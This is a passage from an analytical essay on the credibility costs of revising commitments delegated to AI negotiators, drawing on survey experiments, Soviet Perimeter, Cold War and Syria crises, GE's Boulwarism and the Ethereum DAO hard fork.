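In none of the three studies does Putin revise or withdraw the threat, and participants never learn how the crisis ends. The results therefore give only a rough idea of part of the credibility a principal would lose by revising a commitment. Suppose rivals learned from a revision that a person was still in control, and so treated the principal's next automated threat like an ordinary one. The first study suggests that the principal would lose about 12 points of credibility with the public. The third suggests that it would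 lose almost none with MPs, whose judgement is presumably closer to that of an experienced buyer or diplomat. Any damage to its reputation for resolve, like the damage a human leader suffers by backing down, would be in addition to this loss.

Schwartz and Horowitz expect that if a state falsely claims to have automated its weapons and others find out, they will doubt its later claims. By the same reasoning, a state that had told the truth would find it easier to make the threat again. The surveys did not test either prediction.

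A principal can also avoid making a clear claim. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government might deliberately leave others unsure whether it has switched on an automatic system. This could make its threats somewhat more credible and do less harm to its reputation if it later backed down. A carmaker could similarly decline to discuss whether its managers ever intervene. It could also give a demonstration, such as letting the negotiator walk away from a small contract that the company could easily have saved.

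### The Soviet system that kept a person in charge

The Soviet Union built a system fairly close to the threat in the experiment. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to ensure that the country could launch its missiles in retaliation even if an American strike had killed its leaders.

Podvig (2025) explains the procedure in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. If the leaders suspected an attack, they could send a preliminary command, which was not an order to launch. It opened the channels that could carry a launch order. It also authorised at least one reserve command post to issue that order if the post confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone. Perimeter's command missiles could then send the order to individual silos, bypassing the rest of the chain of command.

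It is unknown how much freedom the people at the reserve post had. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers deep in a bunker who were to launch the command missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 magazine report, describes a single man with a launch button. Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about how automatic the system was.

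Soviet documents from the 1980s do discuss a version of Perimeter much like the one in the experiment. In a period of high tension, the Soviet Union would have switched the system to an automatic mode and told its adversary, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. According to Podvig, the documents show that the idea had too little support among Soviet leaders and that the command system never worked this way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

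The Soviet leadership thus had the chance to give up all human control over a launch and declined it. It may simply have feared a malfunction, and the documents Podvig describes do not establish that it wanted to keep the power to back down. Whatever the reason, a rival that knew of this decision would have good reason to doubt any later claim that a Soviet launch was beyond human control.

The comparison with the carmaker is loose because Perimeter was for a situation in which the leaders were dead and could not change their minds, while the carmaker's managers can step in throughout the dispute. But a mistake by their negotiator would only cost money, so they might be more willing than a government to let it act alone.

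The film *Dr. Strangelove* mocked a doomsday machine that its builders had kept secret, since a secret machine deters nobody. Similarly, the Soviet Union never tried to explain the basic principles of its nuclear command procedures to the United States, according to Podvig. He doubts that an explanation would have helped, because many people were sceptical of the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A principal that restricts its own power to revise an AI negotiator may also struggle to convince others that it has done so.

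Some governments have since promised to keep people in control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites a provision in the American defence act for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a late 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war. Russia has made no such pledge, which is one reason the scenario in the experiment is plausible. These promises reduce the danger of an accidental war, but they make it harder for governments that made them to claim that a threat is beyond their control. A firm that assures its customers that a manager reviews every contract likewise gives up the claim that a threat is beyond its control.

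### Other experiments on delegating to AI

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also suggests that AI could make promises more credible. For example, a system could commit to erasing any private information it receives, which a person can't reliably do because people can't forget at will. The paper calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can create new risks as well as help people cooperate. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish whether people would trust an AI system's promise more than a person's.

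Most experiments on delegation were designed to answer other questions. Samotin (2026) tested whether members of the military rely too heavily on AI recommendations, and described the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited. A principal that relies too heavily on a machine's judgement could be slow to override its negotiator, but for reasons unrelated to how a rival would see the override.

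In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants could let an AI system make their decisions in several economic games. They delegated 42 per cent of decisions when this was hidden from the other players and 38 per cent when it was disclosed. Players who wanted to use the AI to commit themselves would have preferred to delegate openly, so the small preference for secrecy suggests that participants mostly had other motives. Some may have wanted to avoid blame for selfish choices, and delegating also spared participants from writing a justification.

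One set of experiments bears on whether people revise a machine's strategy after a bad result. They used a collective-risk game, in which group members contribute money towards a shared target and risk losing what they have kept if the group falls short. Some participants programmed an agent to play for them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports that these participants kept aiming for the target even when they could revise the agent's strategy, and that a bad first round seemed to affect them less than it affected people who played without agents. Still, most participants said afterwards that they would rather have played themselves.

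The game involved no threats, and a player who changed strategy had no reputation for toughness to lose. If people stick to a programmed strategy even in these conditions, a manager who leaves an AI negotiator alone during a deadlock may be doing so because they chose a plan at the start and see no reason to change it after one bad week, rather than because they are worried about credibility.

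## The record of international crises

In real crises, unlike in the surveys, leaders decide whether to back down, and rivals decide whether to press a government that has backed down. Researchers can therefore study whether rivals treat a retreat as a sign of weakness, and whether leaders refuse to retreat because they expect rivals to see it that way.

None of these crises involved an AI negotiator. A government that drops a demand is changing its own policy, and its rival can usually see the change. The closest equivalent to this is a carmaker that tells its supplier $105 is its final offer and then offers $115.

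### Do rivals remember a retreat?

Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Hitler in the 1930s. The political scientist Daryl Press studied how German leaders judged British and French threats in this period and found that they relied on the military balance rather than on these retreats. German leaders believed the threats when the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. Press also studied how American officials judged the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and again found no sign that they based their predictions on whether it had backed down before. A supplier that thought this way would ask how many batteries the carmaker had left in its warehouse and ignore last year's concession.

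Jonathan Mercer, another political scientist, offers a psychological reason. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. A rival welcomes a retreat, so it concludes that circumstances forced it and doesn't expect the same thing next time. In Mercer's theory, a country can earn a reputation for toughness among its adversaries but not one for weakness.

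One of Mercer's cases is the Korean War. When North Korea attacked the South in 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson was certain that American credibility was at stake. The French feared instead that American resolve would start a major war over territory of little strategic value, according to a passage from Mercer in The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"*. *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes Mercer's finding that leaders in such crises did worry about their reputations, but that these worries were often mistaken.

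The best statistical evidence points the other way. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) studied 2,332 militarised incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. They gave a country a bad-reputation score of 1 in the year after it yielded in a dispute without using force, then lowered the score by 0.1 each year until it reached zero after a decade. They then tested whether other countries were more likely to start a new dispute with a country that had a bad reputation. Their main estimates allow for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy, great-power status and the country's number of recent disputes.

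| Countries compared | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not in the past ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out challengers to whom the country had yielded | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
| Yielded over something else, counting only new territorial challenges | Higher, but possibly by chance |
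| No military victory in the past ten years, against a victory last year | 50% higher |

Yielding had a smaller effect than many traditional measures of power, but a slightly larger one than the difference between a pair of countries that includes a full autocracy and a pair of full democracies. Countries whose leader had backed down and then left office faced about the same extra risk as those whose leader was still in power. If firms are similar, the carmaker could not restore its reputation just by replacing its negotiator or head of purchasing.

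The results of earlier statistical studies were less consistent. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, Paul Huth and his co-authors found that states that made concessions in a crisis did worse against the same opponent later, but also often found that bullying backfired. Another study found that states that had failed to use force faced more challenges from the same opponent, while states that had been defeated faced fewer.

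Press disagrees with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly because they looked at different moments. Press examined what leaders said during a crisis, when new information about troops and offers was arriving. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that by then, leaders' general view of how much a rival cares already reflects its past behavior. Leaders may say, for example, that Britain has little interest in some islands without mentioning the earlier retreats that led them to think so.

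Before Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, its leaders discussed how Britain had acted over Suez and Rhodesia. The foreign minister reasoned from those precedents that Britain always made a deal in the end and would not use force. A historian who read only the papers from the crisis would find Argentine leaders insisting that Britain did not value the islands, and might conclude that Britain's reputation had played no part.

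The statistics have a weakness too, because they show which countries were challenged but not why. A country may yield because of a weakness missing from the data, such as a divided army, and then attract challengers who have noticed the same weakness, which would fit Press's account. The territorial result counts somewhat against this explanation, since a generally weak country should attract territorial challenges after any kind of retreat. But a country that has just yielded over one border may have other borders in dispute, and that could explain much of the fifteenfold difference.

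Retreats appear to affect a state's credibility, but the older claim that a retreat anywhere damages it everywhere looks too strong. Even a sceptic replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably has some influence on its adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

In the carmaker's case, this suggests that the supplier that got $115 would learn the most, other battery suppliers would learn something, and a firm that sells the carmaker office furniture might learn very little. The size of the effect is harder to apply to suppliers. The data set contains only 12 or 13 incidents a year worldwide, so twice the usual risk is still small for most pairs of countries. Suppliers bargain every year and would have many more chances to act on what they had learned.

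The measure also covers every retreat, whether or not the country had promised to stand firm. A supplier that receives $115 learns that the carmaker will pay $115, even if nobody ever called $105 the final offer. Some of the harm from revising an AI negotiator's commitment would therefore come from the concession itself, and the carmaker would have suffered that harm even if the AI had made no commitment.

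### Empty threats that went unpunished

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched crises since 1945 for a public that opposed force before its leader threatened to use it, and then punished the leader for not following through. Such a case would show that voters dislike the broken threat itself. They found no clear example, even though they deliberately chose the crises most favourable to audience cost theory.

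The Suez crisis of 1956 is a clear test of whether states revise their commitments in the middle of a dispute. After Egypt nationalised the canal, Britain and France demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions there, and promised to use whatever force they needed. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within days, after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

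In early November, 44 per cent of the British public thought the military action was wrong and 37 per cent approved. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. In December, 53 per cent thought Britain had been right to accept the ceasefire, and 34 per cent would have fought on. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, but his party increased its majority at the next election. A board that never liked the $105 ultimatum might also be pleased if its managers dropped it.

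Jimmy Carter did suffer politically during the Iran hostage crisis, but Snyder and Borghard attribute this to his policy. By January 1980, 58 per cent of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action to end the crisis. He made his clearest threats of force only in April. The public had already become hawkish and pushed him into making threats that he was reluctant to carry out.

Audiences also care about national honour when nobody has made a threat. Snyder and Borghard quote Schelling's remark that a person who publicly refuses an invitation to play chicken has already played. And contrary to the theory, a leader's dependence on public opinion may make a threat less credible to its target. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, seems to have doubted Eden's ultimatum for this reason. He dropped his plans to go into hiding after he saw films of a mass anti-war rally in London.

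Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012 from great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, summarises the argument and finds a contradiction in it. Trachtenberg held that democratic leaders avoid clear public threats because they don't want public opinion to bind them, and that opponents ignore such threats when leaders make them. But leaders would have no reason to avoid the threats unless withdrawing them carried a penalty, and Slantchev asks why opponents would consistently fail to notice that penalty if it is real.

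Slantchev also finds evidence for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government suffered heavy political damage at home when it accepted a settlement the public saw as humiliating.

Case studies are a poor way to detect a penalty that leaders take care to avoid. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, add that documents may not help much, because a leader who plans to use public anger in bargaining is unlikely to write the plan down. If the public learned of the plan, it might not react as the leader intended. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimated each country's audience costs from its behaviour in disputes rather than from documents. They found that a free press and a history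 of rivalry were important in determining those costs. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the underlying model describes bargaining.

The dispute continues. In 2026, Sawada and colleagues questioned the size of audience costs, partly on the basis of these two studies, and also cited a meta-analysis from that year.

Both sides agree that leaders like to leave themselves a way out. Snyder and Borghard cite a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises that found no case of a threat creating a commitment that did not already exist. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" without naming them, or promised to respond at a time and place of their own choosing. An AI negotiator that announces $105 as a final price gives up that way out.

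### Vietnam and the fear of humiliation

By early 1965 the American-backed government of South Vietnam was losing to communist insurgents supported by the North. On 24 March John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, drafted a memorandum, *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam*, that weighted American aims by percentage. He gave 70 per cent to avoiding "a humiliating US defeat (to our reputation as a guarantor)", 20 per cent to keeping South Vietnam and its neighbours out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to a better, freer life for the South Vietnamese.

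McNaughton thought the situation would probably keep getting worse without extreme measures against the North or large numbers of American troops, and that a negotiated exit would almost certainly humiliate the United States. He wrote that the United States had to emerge as a "good doctor" that had kept its promises, taken risks and been bloodied, however badly the war went. If it didn't, other nations would draw conclusions about how it would behave in cases that mattered to them. He listed the audiences as the communists, the South Vietnamese, America's allies and the American public.

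Much of the memorandum is about how to keep the power to revise a policy while hiding it. McNaughton wanted the bombing of the North to look relentless, so he advised keeping secret any possibility of using "circuit-breakers" to level it off. He warned that sending ground troops had no obvious circuit-breaker, because the United States could hardly withdraw them without admitting defeat. He also prepared excuses in case the effort failed, such as publicising how uniquely hopeless South Vietnam had been, or citing the next coup or outburst of anti-Americanism there as a reason to leave.

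Other officials had the same worry. According to an account of the Pentagon Papers on the website Famous Trials, the word "humiliation" or something like it appears in countless memoranda from that spring and summer. One memorandum warned that humiliation was more likely than success, even after the United States had suffered terrible losses. *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*, a 1965 memorandum by the under secretary of state, George Ball, proposed long negotiations that would let American forces leave without an undignified rush. The government instead chose to escalate by sending 44 American and allied battalions. The Pentagon Papers' *Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces* attributes that decision to a consensus that the United States would neither withdraw nor settle for a stalemate.

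McNaughton's memorandum is strong evidence that a senior official feared for US credibility, because he was writing privately rather than to persuade the public. It doesn't prove that this fear decided the policy. His draft was one paper among many, and *Paper by Secretary of State Rusk* describes the central aim as stopping the North from taking over the South by force.

Presidents also differed in how bound they felt by their public commitments. In the forum *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014), Trachtenberg argues that John F. Kennedy did not consider himself bound to prevent South Vietnam's defeat at any cost, despite his firm public words. Bronwyn Lewis concludes that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger probably wanted only a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and the South's collapse. Richard Betts, commenting on the two essays,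 was "half convinced" and thought both blurred the difference between withdrawing without victory and accepting defeat. A carmaker could create a similar delay by letting the talks lapse and paying $115 two months later under a new contract.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite work by Ted Hopf, who found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing from American conduct in peripheral regions about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. If that finding applies to Vietnam, America's main rival was not drawing the lesson that McNaughton feared most. The war killed more than 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese.

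### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey in return. On the evening of 27 October the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Kennedy said that the missiles in Turkey could be removed within four or five months, but that the president could say nothing about it in public. When Khrushchev set out the bargain in a letter, Robert Kennedy returned the letter and told Dobrynin that its publication could ruin his political career. The United States removed the missiles from Turkey the following April.

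Fear of losing credibility led the United States to make the concession secretly, but did not prevent it. The Soviet Union knew what it had received, so secrecy could not stop it from concluding that the United States would trade under pressure. Secrecy protected Kennedy only from the reactions of American voters, Turkey and the other NATO allies.

American officials worried about what Moscow could observe. Sawada and colleagues quote the record of a meeting at which the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, advised against lowering the alert level of American forces because the Soviets would notice at once and take it as a sign. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose the missile trade openly. Kennedy never used it, so nobody knows whether he would have accepted a public trade.

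The secret also makes the case a poor test of how much a concession actually harms a country's reputation. Khrushchev appeared to have backed down alone, and observers judged both countries on that incomplete account for years.

### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 Barack Obama said that using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line. A year later the Syrian military attacked suburbs of Damascus with sarin, and Doctors Without Borders put the deaths at 355. *Fighting for Credibility* notes that Obama and his senior officials then tied the need for a response to the credibility of that warning in every press conference and congressional hearing. The British parliament voted against joining airstrikes, and Obama asked Congress for approval. Before Congress decided, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the United States accepted.

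A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2013), written before the Russian offer, argued that Obama's standing had already faded as Syria used the weapons without consequence. Others later reported that Israelis had begun to question American protection, and that Saudis doubted the United States would contain Iran. The American Conservative disputed that the damage was great, noting that the analyst Ian Bremmer, who claimed it was, agreed that not attacking had been the better choice. The Saudis had been sceptical since 2011, when Obama did not protect the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak.

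Obama denied that the threat had been empty, arguing that the threat of force had brought Syria to a diplomatic solution, as E-International Relations reports. Syria did surrender its declared stockpile, though investigators later found that it had used chemical weapons again. A threat that achieves part of what a leader demanded is hard to classify as kept or broken, so Obama had a better excuse than most leaders have.

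Some critics took the vote in London to mean that future British parliaments would authorise force only to defend British territory. War on the Rocks points out that this prediction proved false, which shows that observers can read too much into a single retreat. But the failed prediction is little evidence of whether Syria, Russia or Iran took the United States less seriously, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the United States had carried out airstrikes in 2013.

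The defence analyst Stephen Biddle (2013) told Congress that backing down over Syria would do significant harm but was still the least bad course. If American interests didn't justify a long commitment, he argued, it was better to stop early, before losing much. He also doubted that limited airstrikes would preserve credibility if they left the Syrian president in power and the war unresolved. By the same reasoning, a carmaker that expects to end up paying $115 gains little by first letting the factory stand idle for a week.

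Obama's officials talked about credibility more openly than McNaughton did, yet the United States kept fighting in Vietnam and backed down in Syria. Public talk of credibility therefore does not reliably predict what a government will do. It may express a real fear, but leaders can also use it to win support for a policy they prefer for other reasons.

### When the fear is larger than the cost

In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"*, Press writes that the leaders he studied ignore their enemies' past actions when judging credibility, yet assume that those enemies will judge them by their own record. These leaders take care to keep their commitments.

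If Press is right, fear of losing credibility can prevent a revision even where the actual loss would be small. The principal in the earlier example can accept 50 out of 100 or hold out for 70. Suppose it thinks the rival is 40 per cent likely to give way, so holding out is worth 28 on average. It believes that revising its AI negotiator's commitment and accepting 50 would lose it 30 in credibility and leave it with 20, so it holds out. If the real loss is only 5, revising would have left it with 45.

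Such a mistake is hard to discover. A principal that holds firm and meets no further challenges can credit its firmness, and one that revises and later faces a tough demand can blame the revision, though the demand might have come anyway. But the belief may be roughly correct. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that most sceptics have no good explanation for why so many leaders would care about reputation if it never mattered, and their figures suggest that some caution is justified. The cases show that leaders can intensely fear damage to their reputation, but not how often they exaggerate it, because nobody has measured the feared damage and the actual damage in the same dispute.

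The fear of losing a reputation for resolve can also do harm. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite a finding that, among long-standing rivals, countries that have backed down are more likely to start a later dispute, perhaps to restore their reputations. When Cambodia seized the American container ship Mayaguez in 1975, after the US defeat in Vietnam, Gerald Ford's administration responded aggressively to demonstrate resolve. A carmaker that had just conceded $115 might similarly try to repair its reputation by ordering its negotiator to be harsher with the other forty suppliers. This could cause several new deadlocks, even though those suppliers had never thought about the carmaker's reputation.

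A firm can test its fears more easily than a government can. The carmaker could let its negotiator visibly concede on a few small contracts chosen at random, then compare those suppliers' next offers with everyone else's. If the two groups asked for similar prices, the managers would have less reason to leave the battery negotiator at $105.

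## A company that would not move and a software community that did

In 1946 a long strike led General Electric (GE), a large American maker of electrical equipment, to raise its pay offer from 10 cents an hour to 18½ cents. Its managers resolved that workers should never again gain by striking. They began making a single public offer that they refused to improve under pressure, and they hardly ever gave way. The developers and users of Ethereum, a computer network that holds money and runs contracts, also made a public commitment when they advertised a ledger that nobody could alter. But after a thief took tens of millions of dollars from a fund on it in 2016, they altered the ledger within five weeks.

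### GE's single offer

Outsiders called GE's method Boulwarism, after Lemuel Boulware, the vice president who developed it. Kaufman (1969) described the method in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company*, an appeal court's opinion on the 1960 talks. GE asked its local managers what workers wanted, worked out what it could afford, and drew up a complete set of proposals. It then advertised these to employees and the public through plant newspapers, letters, radio and television, much as it sold its appliances. GE said it would correct the offer if someone pointed out a fact it had missed, but not merely because a union disagreed. Its managers disliked ordinary haggling because it let a union take credit for money the company had always meant to pay.

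In 1960 GE had about 250,000 employees. The International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers (IUE) represented 70,000, other unions represented 50,000, and the rest had no union. GE offered nearly the same terms to everyone, and told workers without a union that joining one would gain them nothing. If it improved the IUE's terms, it would have to pay everyone else more and would lose its best argument against unions. The carmaker has never promised its forty other suppliers equal terms, so conceding on batteries would harm it less.

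*General Electric Co* (1964) also allows a rough comparison of talks before and after GE publicised its offer. It is a decision by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the law on bargaining with unions. In 1955 GE previewed its offer to the IUE's president, James Carey, over dinner. Carey asked for a few days to negotiate before the company announced anything. GE agreed, and added a right to reopen talks on job security in 1958. It then published the improved offer.

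On 29 August 1960 GE previewed its next offer at another dinner, and Carey again asked it to wait, warning that publicity would "freeze" the company's position. This time GE waited only two days before releasing the offer. Publicity may not be the only reason GE conceded less than in 1955. The company had also come to regret the cost of the 1955 contract and wanted a cheaper one.

### The talks of 1960

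Over the next two months, a typical employee at some of the larger plants received more than 100 written messages from GE about the negotiations. On 20 September the company declared that its whole offer was on the table. It also began giving the proposed pay rise to employees without a union, before the IUE had agreed to anything. Carey asked whether also extending the new pension terms to these employees would inhibit later changes. Philip Moore, GE's chief negotiator, replied that the company had to take that into account.

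Moore also overrode a colleague, which hardened GE's position. When the colleague said GE could consider an earlier start for some pension increases, Moore told the union that the company had nothing under consideration.

On 28 September, four days before the strike, a union negotiator made a last suggestion that local unions divert some of the money GE had already offered into extra pay for laid-off workers, at no added cost to the company. Moore answered that GE had told employees this was its offer, and "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". He added that the answer was no in any case.

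The strike lasted about three weeks, and the IUE then accepted GE's terms almost unchanged. Even so, GE had revised its position several times over the years, and each time it had a way to avoid appearing to give in.

| Date | What GE changed | Why it need not have looked like a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Improved its offer to the IUE after settling with other unions | A pay settlement in another industry counted as a new fact |
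| 1955 | Added the right to reopen talks on job security | Employees had not yet seen the offer |
| August 1960 | Added an option to renegotiate wages in 1962 | Employees had not yet seen the offer |
| September 1960 | Let the union exchange part of a later pay rise for a holiday and longer vacations | GE called it a rearrangement that employees had asked for |
| October 1960 | Let local unions decide whether to adopt a retraining scheme | The union was already giving in |

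The change of September 1960 was a small concession that GE did not acknowledge. The Board's trial examiner calculated that over the three-year contract the holiday and vacations would cost GE slightly more than the pay they replaced. Yet a plant manager told employees that the company had added nothing, and GE presented the change in a television commercial as a response to what workers wanted, so the union got no credit.

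A carmaker that follows this example would make its concessions before it announces that $105 is final. After that, it would look for ways to offer more without changing the price, such as ordering a larger volume or paying sooner. Its AI negotiator could do this without any revision if its instructions fixed only the price.

### A duty to remain able to yield

American law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith, but not to concede anything. In 1964 the NLRB ruled that GE had broken this duty. The majority relied partly on specific acts, such as withholding cost figures and approaching local unions behind the national negotiators' backs. It also objected that GE had "consciously placed itself in a position where it could not give unfettered consideration" to the union's proposals.

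Two of the Board's members resisted that second argument. Howard Jenkins agreed that GE's specific acts were unlawful, but thought any party should be free to decide its final position in advance and to say so. Boyd Leedom, who dissented in part, complained that GE could not tell from the ruling what it could lawfully say to its employees.

A federal appeals court upheld the Board in 1969 by two votes to one. Kaufman, writing for the majority, said that GE could still make its best offer first and need not haggle. But an employer could not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about his firmness that "he is himself unable to alter a position once taken". Kaufman saw no difference between an employer who leaves on a long vacation, with orders that the negotiator must not budge, and one who stays and repeats the order daily.

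The employer on vacation uses almost the same tactic as Schelling's buyer with the absent directors. An American employer that gave an AI negotiator a wage limit and announced that nobody could change it before the talks ended would probably face the same complaint from a union. The duty covers only employers and unions, so the carmaker could still lock its limit on batteries.

Sterry Waterman, the second judge in the majority, objected more narrowly that GE had advertised firmness itself as a policy, which staked its pride and its reputation for truthfulness on never changing its offer. He thought a company could advertise its offer, call it fair and say that it currently saw no reason to change it. GE seems to have become more careful. Kaufman's opinion quotes a newspaper report from October 1969 in which a company spokesman, asked whether a new offer was final, replied "Not necessarily".

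GE argued that it had wanted an agreement and had reached one, that the law let it refuse concessions and protected its right to put its views to employees, and that it had made changes during the talks anyway. Some outside observers also saw merit in the method. *Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining*, in the Michigan Law Review, said it seemed able to achieve the same results as haggling, but more efficiently.

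Henry Friendly, the dissenting judge, accepted much of this defence. He pointed out that unions do the same thing when they win a good contract from one employer and announce that they will take no less from the others. He agreed that the more loudly people state a position, the harder they find it to change it without losing face. But Congress had preferred that danger to letting a government agency police what employers and unions said.

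Friendly also doubted that GE had left itself unable to change its offer. GE had improved an insurance clause that the union especially disliked, and had cut what union representatives paid towards their pensions. The majority thought these changes minor, and said that the lower pension contributions merely applied new actuarial figures. Friendly also disagreed with the majority about why GE refused the union's proposal on 28 September. He thought its negotiators objected because GE had opposed extra pay for laid-off workers on principle since 1958, and because the proposal came too late for serious consideration.

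If Friendly was right, the best evidence that GE feared looking weak is much less persuasive. Moore gave two answers in one sentence, and we cannot tell from the record whether he would have accepted the proposal had GE never advertised its offer. His remark may also have been a tactic, since telling a union that you would look ridiculous if you changed your offer is a good way to convince it that you won't.

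It is also not clear that GE benefited from its firmness. The company got the contract it wanted in 1960, but it faced a strike and nine years of litigation. By October 1969 its unions were on strike again, partly over another "fair, firm offer", so twenty years of the practice had apparently not convinced them that striking was useless.

### The theft from the DAO

Ethereum keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and check. Operators called miners add new transactions to it in batches called blocks. The network runs smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out its currency, ether. Ethereum's promoters had advertised applications that would run exactly as programmed, with no chance of interference by a third party.

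The DAO was an investment fund whose rules were written as such a program. On 17 June 2016 an attacker began to drain it. Ethereum's co-founder described the method in a notice posted that day, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016). The fund had a function that let investors split off their share into a new fund. The attacker made this function call itself again before the first call had finished, and so collected the same ether many times. AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), a post on an investor's blog, put the amount taken at roughly $40 million.

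The program's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for about 27 days, so the community had a deadline. Buterin first described a proposal to freeze the stolen ether without reversing any transaction, which would leave time to discuss how investors might recover it. Some people did not want even a freeze. A week later, Szilágyi (2016) wrote in *DAO Wars* that people were still arguing over whether there was a problem to fix, since the program had done what its code allowed.

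A security flaw then ruled out the freeze, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to recover the money by essentially stealing it again, as Fortune (2016) described it, and partly succeeded. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that creates a new version of the ledger. Miners, currency exchanges and other businesses would each have to choose between the new version and the old one.

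Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no decision was the right one and that no single body could make it. Wilcke was writing for the Ethereum Foundation, which funded much of Ethereum's development. The foundation's developers would write the change, and carbonvote, an online poll of ether holders, would decide whether their software applied it by default. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87 per cent in favour.

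The change took effect on 20 July. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) reported that about 85 per cent of miners had adopted it. The new software moved roughly 12 million ether into a contract from which the DAO's investors could withdraw their money, far more than the attacker had taken, because it included the ether that the friendly hackers had moved to safety. The earlier transactions stayed on the ledger, followed by one large transfer that the old rules would not have allowed.

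### Two ledgers

Some users kept running the old ledger, in which the attacker still had the ether, and named it Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation would put its resources into the altered ledger. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned currency on both ledgers.

Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence opposed rescuing the investors on grounds of credibility. Its supporters admitted that the rescue had felt right at first, but they argued that if a majority can change one transaction because it disapproves of the owner, nobody can be sure of any transaction, and one person's ether is no longer as good as another's. They called the poll unrepresentative and complained that the developers had first described it as unofficial, then relied on it. Their rule was "Code is law", and they would accept changes that repaired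 or upgraded the technology but none that reversed a payment.

The other side could reply that the original commitment was never that strict. On the day of the attack, Buterin advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into one contract, but made an exception for some systems that the community could easily repair with a hard fork. AVC considered such forks inevitable and noted that confidence in Bitcoin had recovered after its ledger split in 2013. But that split was an accident, so it is weak evidence about how people respond when a community deliberately changes who owns what.

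Altering the ledger has not obviously harmed Ethereum since then. Its currency has remained worth far more in total than Ethereum Classic's. The community also did not make a habit of such changes. When a fault in a different set of contracts locked up more than 500,000 ether in 2017, the community did not alter the ledger to release it. Ethereum Classic kept its rule against altering the ledger but had far fewer miners. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained control of most of its computing power and rewrote recent transactions.

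None of this measures trust directly. Most of the developers and businesses chose the altered ledger, and their support could have made it more valuable even if many users trusted it less. But the loss of credibility that Ethereum Classic's supporters predicted was not large enough to ruin that ledger.

### Why one side moved

The stakes alone might explain why Ethereum's community revised its commitment and GE did not. The community could recover a large sum, some of which probably belonged to the people voting, and the only loser would be an anonymous thief. Ethereum's investors had no reason to think that the thief would return the money. GE could have avoided a strike by backing down, but the union was likely to give way, as GE expected, and backing down risked seriously damaging GE's credibility and encouraging every other union it dealt with.

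The two commitments also had different purposes. GE meant its offer to put pressure on the unions, so improving it when they pushed back would defeat its purpose. Ethereum made its promise to reassure users, and many of them evidently found it more reassuring to get stolen money back than to see the promise kept. An AI negotiator's final price resembles GE's offer more closely. Correcting a fault in the negotiator resembles the DAO rescue, especially if the other side has exploited the fault.

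Neither GE nor Ethereum's developers could have changed position in secret. GE's offer was in every plant newspaper, and anyone could inspect Ethereum's ledger. The carmaker, by contrast, could hide a concession from most of its suppliers.

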